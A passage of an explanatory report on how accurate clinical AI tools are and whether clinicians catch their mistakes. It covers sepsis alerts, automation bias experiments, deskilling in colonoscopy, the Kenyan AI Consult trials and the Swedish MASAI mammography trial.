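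At the cut-off Michigan used, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Just 12% of the alerts were correct. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic later released the second version that Wong and colleagues tested. At Michigan, it caught 60% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83%, the same as the original's in 2021. The two studies covered different patients and may not have counted cases in the same way, but the new version seems to catch nearly twice the share of cases at the same false alarm rate.

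Clinicians might not have noticed that the sepsis model had improved. Only 13% of the new version's alerts at Michigan were correct, compared with 12% of the original's, because sepsis was less common in the later study (4.1% of stays, against about 7%). The improvement is in detecting patients the original would have missed, which a nurse who judges the model by its alerts would hardly see. Even at the best of the four health systems in the later study, about three in four alerts were false, so complaints about false alarms are still justified, although the model has become much better.

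### Image-reading software at new hospitals

Image-reading software often does worse on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data. In 2022, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 image-reading algorithms and compared their performance on the developers' own data with their performance on data from elsewhere. Seventy (81%) did worse on the outside data. For 21 (24%), performance fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can make a useful tool mediocre.

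Most of the algorithms were research projects, so commercial products may do better. The review also found that 16 of the 86 algorithms did at least as well on outside data, but a hospital can't tell in advance whether its software will be one of them. The Welsh professionals who ranked doubts about AI's performance in their own patients above every other barrier therefore had a valid concern, and a good average result from another hospital would give them little reason to change their minds.

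### Whether answers hold up across questions and patients

Language models can change their advice when someone repeats a question or alters an irrelevant detail. In NOHARM, all the models did worse on the altered cases, but the clinical tools' performance fell less than the general models'. A doctor who uses a clinical tool should therefore see its advice change less often because of an irrelevant detail in the patient's history, but should still expect some changes.

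Performance also depends heavily on the disease. Cortico estimated how much each model's score might change if the test had used different cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, with a range of 69.5 to 77.3 when Cortico varied the patients but kept the same mix of diseases. When Cortico also varied the diseases, the range widened to 56.6–87.3. For GLM-5.3, a weaker model, the range with varied diseases was 8.9 to 66.3. A model could therefore perform much better or worse than its published score in a clinic that sees an unusual mix of diseases.

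AI models do particularly badly with complicated patients. Cortico excluded cases where the patient's summary did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. In an audit, models gave unsafe answers to 27.0% of the excluded cases, compared with 14.8% of those it kept. Doctors can't exclude such patients, for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

Some groups of patients also get worse results than others. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that AI models tested on large collections of chest X-rays more often wrongly labelled patients as healthy if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. At Davis, doctors reported possible bias in only four of the 356 scribe notes, but each doctor assessed about 11 notes, too few to notice if a scribe made slightly more errors for one group than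 for another.

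## Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

The usual safeguard against an inaccurate tool is to have a clinician check its output. In experiments, clinicians caught some of the mistakes but accepted many others, sometimes abandoning their own correct answers. They also rejected a lot of good advice.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, warns that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always. Hospitals assume they are when they give staff a chatbot and tell them to check the answers. The exemption in US law for decision support whose basis a professional can independently review rests on the same assumption.

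### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI didn't suggest it. Failing to act may be the bigger danger with language models, since most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions. A doctor who reads a plan that leaves out a blood test may not think of the test either.

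Clinicians can make the mistake of accepting a tool's bad advice or rejecting its good advice. Those with calibrated trust seldom do either, because they rely on the tool when it is likely to be right and override it when it is likely to be wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries responded to correct and incorrect AI answers. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time.

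A perfectly calibrated physician would score 100% on both figures, while one who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. These physicians clearly used their own judgement, but they chose wrongly in about a third of each kind of disagreement.

### What 101 generalists did with AI advice

The NOHARM trial shows how doctors use a strong model when researchers haven't altered its advice. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalists six cases each. For two cases, the doctors could search the internet and consult reference works but not use AI. For another two, they could chat with GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time. For the last two, they could use anything, including GPT-5.4 and commercial products such as OpenEvidence. The doctors wrote a plan for each case, and the researchers scored it the same way as the AI systems' answers.

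Access to AI raised the doctors' scores by more than chance would explain, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between generalists without AI and the best models working alone.

One reason is that many doctors barely used the assistant. AI was available for 404 of the plans, but the chat transcripts cover only 222 of them, from 72 of the 101 doctors. Some of the other doctors used a different AI product. Those who chatted with GPT-5.4 averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with a better score.

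In the transcripts, doctors also left a substantial number of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the doctors had contributed useful ideas that the AI had missed. But they lost more by ignoring its advice than they would have by copying all of it, including the mistakes.

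The trial probably overstates how much good advice real patients would lose, because doctors who leave something out of a written plan have not always rejected it. Compared with the models, the doctors made relatively more errors in counselling and fewer in diagnosis, and a doctor may well give a patient advice that they didn't write down for a study.

Earlier trials found a similar gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved doctors' scores, though in one the doctors also took longer. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in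 either trial.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers have tested whether doctors notice AI mistakes by deliberately adding errors to its recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional resources or both. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

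Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group's first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18 points. Because only half of that group's cases had flawed advice, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

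An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

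| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures may not apply to a working clinic, because the AI product was made up and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

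Two pathology studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, AI made 0.6% of readings less accurate and a larger share more accurate.

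These percentages look reassuring partly because they are shares of all readings, including the many in which the AI was right and automation bias could do no harm. The same is true of the dermatology study, in which physicians switched from a correct answer to CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But CORA gave wrong advice to a physician who was initially right in only 48 of those decisions, and the physician switched in 35% of them. A hospital that wants to know how much harm a tool does needs the first figure, but the second better measures whether clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

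*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with incorrect AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a problem for tools that advise generalists on specialist questions, because the doctors who most need the advice are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

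There is little evidence from real consultations. In one randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. It doesn't show that they noticed its mistakes, because the notes would also look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

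### What clinicians say about checking

Clinicians are more confident in their ability to catch mistakes than these experiments justify. In Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey, 73% of American doctors and nurses were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source. Still, 77% said they verify AI output, mainly by checking databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or following the links to its sources.

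The survey didn't test whether the confident clinicians were right, and the 77% figure doesn't show how often or how thoroughly clinicians check. Someone who looks up one answer in ten could truthfully say they verify AI output. The physicians in Pakistan had access to conventional resources and spent an average of 12.5 minutes per case, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. Wolters Kluwer surveyed a different group, but it would be surprising if American clinicians with a full waiting room were much more thorough.

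Employers seem to give clinicians little guidance on checking AI output. Of the 27% of respondents who knew of a published AI policy at their organisation, only 35% knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy of AI output, which is about 9% of the whole sample. The rest apparently decide for themselves how to check an answer.

### Why a more accurate tool may not be much safer

The number of mistakes that reach patients depends on both the tool and the person checking it:

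errors reaching patients = errors made × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a tool makes 5 errors in every 100 outputs and clinicians catch 80% of them, so one error reaches a patient. The developer then reduces the error rate to 1 in 100. Clinicians come to trust the tool, check its outputs less carefully and catch only 30% of its errors, so 0.7 errors per 100 outputs still reach patients. The tool makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number reaching patients has fallen by less than a third.

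| Hypothetical tool | Errors per 100 outputs | Share caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Five times as accurate, same checking | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Five times as accurate, less checking | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Twice as accurate, less checking | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 |

A smaller improvement could make patients less safe, as in the last row. With 2.5 errors per 100 outputs, clinicians would have to catch at least 60% of them to keep patients as safe as they were with the original tool. The fivefold improvement avoids this risk because at most one error per 100 outputs could reach a patient, even if nobody checked them.

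The example uses invented catch rates and treats every error as equally harmful. We don't know whether checking declines this much. Wu and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept a model's errors when it is generally accurate. This is plausible because a clinician who has read 99 correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and checking takes time. But the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust and had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much those suggestions contributed.

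### Whether clinicians lose their own skills

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on a tool. It would make clinicians less likely to catch the tool's mistakes, even when they try to check carefully. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 74% of clinicians were worried about deskilling.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in 2025. Four centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps during the examination, and doctors then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the software was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4%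 of these examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

Chance is unlikely to explain that fall, but other explanations are possible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that it is unclear whether patients in the later period were randomly assigned to go without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for polyps. But one difference between the groups strengthens the result. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up.

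The effect on patients' health is even less certain. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell, but the drop could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Omer Ahmad of University College London nevertheless called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment reported by Healthcare in Europe.

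Other doctors dispute what the result means. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors with a reliable tool practise spotting polyps less and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the software switched off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried, citing research in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over less of the image, as if waiting for the software to mark something.

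In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also suggested that deskilling might make AI look better than it is. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without AI, part of the eight-point difference would come from their loss of skill and not from a benefit of the software. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it could only have happened in trials where the same doctors worked both with and without AI.

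Three months is a short time for specialists with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without the software, which should be easier to reverse. Trainees could be at greater risk because they might never acquire the skill. The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which software engineers who did a task with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

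### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing sources is the most popular remedy, and clinicians ask for it. In the dermatology study, physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer before deciding what to do. The results by judgement were:

| What the physician thought of the sources | Accepted correct advice when wrong | Resisted wrong advice when right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
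| None supported the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians were helped to accept a correct answer by sources that seemed to support it, but most gave up their own correct answer when the sources seemed to support a wrong one. A source can be about the right disease and the right drug without proving the claim. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad sources. Still, these physicians had to assess every source, which is more than many would do at work. The result weakens the assumption in US law that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently.

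Explanations can also fail to help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another study, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

A tool can also withhold its prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI's predictions, and 62% when the system withheld some of them. But with some predictions withheld, clinicians also missed more cases of disease overall. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient had no disease, which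 would be the second form of automation bias. Telling clinicians that the tool is uncertain might avoid this problem, but that needs its own test.

In the trial in Pakistan, bad advice still affected physicians who had received 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they have had such training. But a course could help doctors benefit from good advice without helping them resist bad advice, because these are separate skills.

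A second AI could also check the first, without relying on a tired person to stay alert. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of leading models. Answers improved more when a different model reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own, but the combination reliably beat the best single model only when the strongest model gave the final answer. A hospital that used a cheap model to check an expensive one could get worse advice.

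In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, says "there is no established solution" to deskilling yet. Practicing with the AI switched off is sensible, but so far it is only a proposal.

### Whether doubt protects patients

Doubt about accuracy protects patients when a tool is wrong and costs them useful advice when it is right. The balance depends on which happens more often when the tool and the clinician disagree. The dermatology study's counts make it possible to compare what the physicians did with some simple alternatives:

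| Approach to CORA's advice | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always accept it | 644 | 87.5% |
| Choose correctly whenever either was right | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians who distrusted CORA completely would have done worst. Always accepting its answer would have produced 36 more correct answers than the physicians' own judgement, because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements where one side was right. Doctors in the NOHARM trial would also have gained by adding all of the AI's recommendations to their plans.

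Some people conclude that doctors should step aside. An essay in *JAMA*, described in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also does better than the two together. On present evidence this may well be true of average scores on written cases, but averages hide the cases that only the physicians got right. In the last row of the table, the physicians were right 48 times when CORA was wrong, and a system without them would lose all of those correct answers. Exam scores also count every mistake equally, while one missed cancer could outweigh many small gains.

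Doubt is most useful when it concerns a particular answer. Physicians who found no support for a suggestion in CORA's sources kept 23 of 25 correct answers that they would have lost by deferring, but they also rejected 33 of 50 correct suggestions. General distrust of AI is harder to defend. It may keep a doctor from consulting a good tool at all, and although most users in surveys say they worry about errors, the surveys don't show that this worry returns when a plausible wrong answer appears. If a tool is usually right when it disagrees with its users, as CORA was, general distrust probably harms patients more than it helps them. But a nurse who doubted the sepsis alerts described earlier would usually be right, because most of those alerts were false.

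## What evidence would reduce the concern

Clinicians deciding whether to trust a particular tool ask for independent validation and clinical trials. Each provides only part of the evidence they need, and by the time researchers publish a trial, the model they tested is often out of date.

### What clinicians ask for

In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of doctors considered it important that a tool be validated by a trusted body and monitored over time, the highest share for any of the 21 factors. Far fewer considered it important that leaders in their practice or specialty recommended the tool (48%) or that other physicians they knew used it (44%). The association also asked which kinds of evidence doctors look for, allowing two choices. Of the 422 who answered, 50% chose peer-reviewed literature, 40% chose US clinical trials and 24% chose openness about physicians' role in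 developing the product.

Doctors want practical help as well as evidence. When 1,262 doctors picked the two things that would most help them evaluate or introduce a tool, 33% picked clinical evidence, 25% a step-by-step guide, and 24% access to experts or to practices that had already succeeded with it.

When Wolters Kluwer asked doctors and nurses to rank five criteria for choosing a tool, 51% put a trusted medical maker first or second, and 49% put clearance by the FDA or similar regulatory backing first or second (58% of doctors and 42% of nurses). Only 16% ranked a colleague's recommendation that high.

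Few clinicians can run a trial themselves, so they rely on a maker's reputation or a regulator's approval instead. Neither measures how often a tool is wrong. Most of the chatbots they use have no FDA clearance, and clearance doesn't guarantee that a tool helps patients. Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, notes that the FDA does not require trials before it approves clinical AI. In 1998, the FDA approved early mammogram software that later studies found ineffective in clinical settings.

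### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, such as NOHARM | How often different tools make mistakes on the same written cases | How the tool performs on a hospital's own patients |
| Local validation | How often the tool makes mistakes on those patients | Whether its advice would change their care |
| Randomised trial | Whether care or health improves when clinicians have the tool | Rare harms, and the performance of later versions |
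| Post-market surveillance | Rare harms and changes over time | Whether the tool caused a change, if there is no comparison group |

A hospital can test an AI tool locally without affecting anyone's care. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads the record as a clinician types and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its "shadow mode", in which a language model analyses each visit and the software stores the alerts without showing them to the clinician. A hospital could run a new tool this way to learn how many alerts its staff would get and, if experts reviewed a sample, how many would be right. That would address the Welsh professionals' main doubt, but it would not show whether staff would act on the alerts.

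A small test that finds no errors proves less than it seems to. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult. One had too little documentation to judge, and none of the other 99 contained unsafe advice. But if a tool makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

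highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

Under the statistical rule of three, a tool that makes no severe errors in 300 cases could still have a true severe error rate of about 1%, which would mean ten severe errors a day for an organisation with 1,000 visits a day. Penda's 99 cases without a severe error are compatible with a rate of about 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a severe error. The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample and that reviewers recognise every severe error, so a real test may provide weaker evidence.

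Only routine use produces enough cases to detect rarer harms. Penda's clinical leaders could see the inputs, alerts and final records for more than 8,000 AI analyses a day, and staff quickly reviewed any case in which a patient had an adverse event. They found none in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm. Adverse event reports can easily miss errors of omission, because nobody reports a missing warning. Reviewing a random sample of visits without alerts would help to find these errors.

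Regulators do not always require this evidence. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, and US law exempts some decision support tools from FDA review. For tools like these, much of the testing is left to the organisations that buy or build them.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

A randomised trial has also tested AI Consult, and it was one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patients' health, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Both groups used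 the same electronic records, but 52 officers also saw AI Consult's signals (green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones) and could accept or ignore its suggestions.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

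Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjusted estimate and the raw rates can point in opposite directions because the two groups had very different shares of patients from some clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the comparison group. If patients there tended to do worse regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. The 23% decrease in treatment failures mentioned in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) is the adjusted estimate, not a fall in the raw rate.

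The panel rated 2,000 of the clinical officers' records, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with AI for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, which could improve a note without changing what happened to the patient. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition, although some of these comparisons covered few patients.

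The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It considered 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% plainly unsafe. The early audit covered a different version and all kinds of advice, so the two results are not directly comparable. They are consistent, though, because a tool that gave unsafe advice 1.1% of the time would have about a one in three chance of giving none in 99 cases.

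Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought their decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, officers must have ignored at least some good advice in most of these unjustified decisions. In their trial, American generalists also left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations.

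The Kenyan trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. By the rule of three, with no such events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### The earlier study of 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues had already studied the tool at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, again with about half of the clinicians randomly assigned to use it. They had 108 physicians look for mistakes in a random sample of 5,666 visits, rather than tracking what happened to patients. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

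| | Earlier study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Quality of care, as rated by physicians | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Was the difference in health significant? | No | No |
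| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The result calls for caution because OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits. However, the raters did not know which visits had involved AI, and the later trial, which OpenAI did not help design or analyze, also found better diagnoses and treatment plans. The evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians write down is therefore fairly strong, but neither study shows that it makes patients healthier.

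### Why patients' health is hard to change

In the earlier study, the tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If that is a 13% reduction, the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits where clinicians didn't have the tool. Yet only 4.3% of the patients from those visits who answered a follow-up call said they weren't feeling better, so most errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed within days.

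Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than there might be elsewhere.

A 14-day follow-up may be too short to detect some of AI Consult's benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect that a specialist later confirmed. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, a trial with such a short follow-up might have counted the visit as a success.

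Rare outcomes also require enormous trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, researchers need roughly this many patients in each group:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, the number needed is about 17,000. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues therefore planned for 50% more patients, and the last column of the table includes the same increase.

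| Failure rate with AI (2.0% without) | Patients per group | Both groups, allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 1.6% | 17,300 | 52,000 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 |

The Kenyan trial was large enough, as planned, to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. It had little chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%, though that would be worthwhile for a tool that costs 4 cents per patient. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

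Even a fall to 1.6% may be optimistic. Suppose that one in 20 of the treatment errors AI Consult prevents would otherwise have led to treatment failure. Preventing 7 errors per 100 visits would then reduce the failure rate by about 0.36 percentage points, to roughly 1.6%. If only one in 100 would have led to failure, the rate would fall to just over 1.9%, and a trial would need around 600,000 patients per group to detect the difference.

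Doctors who want proof that AI improves patients' health before they use it in primary care may wait a very long time. A more realistic standard is blinded ratings of the care itself and a trial large enough to rule out serious harm.

### What the Swedish mammography trial achieved

The evidence is stronger for breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

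The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if the top of that range stayed below 1.20, and it did.

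AI improved sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. It reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial of AI Consult showed a fall in its main outcome, and MASAI's outcome was even rarer. MASAI is more persuasive because its tool saved nearly half of the reading work, which makes a result of "no worse" valuable. AI Consult did not replace anyone's work, so it needed to show a benefit. MASAI could also count cancers confirmed by further tests, while the best results in Kenya depended on physicians' opinions of written records.

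The Kenyan trial's adjusted estimate had an upper limit of 1.08, which would also have met MASAI's standard for "no worse". But Agweyu and colleagues had not set such a standard beforehand, and they warn against treating their result as proof of equal safety. Researchers planning similar trials could set one in advance, because showing that a cheap tool does no harm may be easier than showing that it cures more people.

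MASAI's results seem to have influenced professional bodies and health services. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the trial a milestone and treats AI-supported reading as part of the future of screening. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported reading. They started before the final results came out in January 2026, so the earlier results or the shortage of breast radiologists may have been enough to persuade them.

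### When the evidence is about an old model

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with stronger models long before the results appeared in summer 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

Studies commonly test old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. In those from 2026, the median model was 531 days old when the study appeared online, and 68.7% of the publications tested a model at least a year old. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) that the typical delay between a model's release and the publication of a medical study of it grew from about four months in 2023 to 18 months in 2026.

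Randomised trials, which doctors value most, tested the oldest models. Of the trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, 62% tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. They attribute this more to researchers' choice of model than to the time trials take, because trials of models still under development were no further behind than other kinds of study. If they are right, researchers could make trials more useful by starting with a current model.

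A newer version of an AI model may be better at detecting some cancers but not others. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update brought no improvement on the cancers radiologists most needed help finding.

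Error rates measured on one model don't carry over to a new one, but much of what Penda learned about using a model probably does. Its staff found that advice came too late if a clinician had already explained the plan to the patient, and that clinicians began to ignore red alerts if there were too many. Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. None of these problems was specific to GPT-4o, and Penda designed AI Consult to allow switching to another model.

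An organisation can also reuse its test cases when a model is updated. Suppose a hospital runs 3,000 stored past visits through a new model, and the advice differs substantially from the old model's in 240. Experts could review those 240 to see which version does better, and a sample of the rest to look for errors that both versions make. The hospital could then run the new model on current patients for a few weeks without showing clinicians its advice. This would not show how clinicians respond to the new version, so the hospital would still need to monitor it after the switch.

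### Whether evidence changes what clinicians do

Good evidence can reduce the concern only if clinicians respond to it. Some researchers have tested whether they do with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in several ways. Hendrix gave 91 American primary care clinicians 15 such choices about AI for reading mammograms. The products differed in how many cancers they missed, how many false alarms they raised, what kind of studies supported them, and other features.

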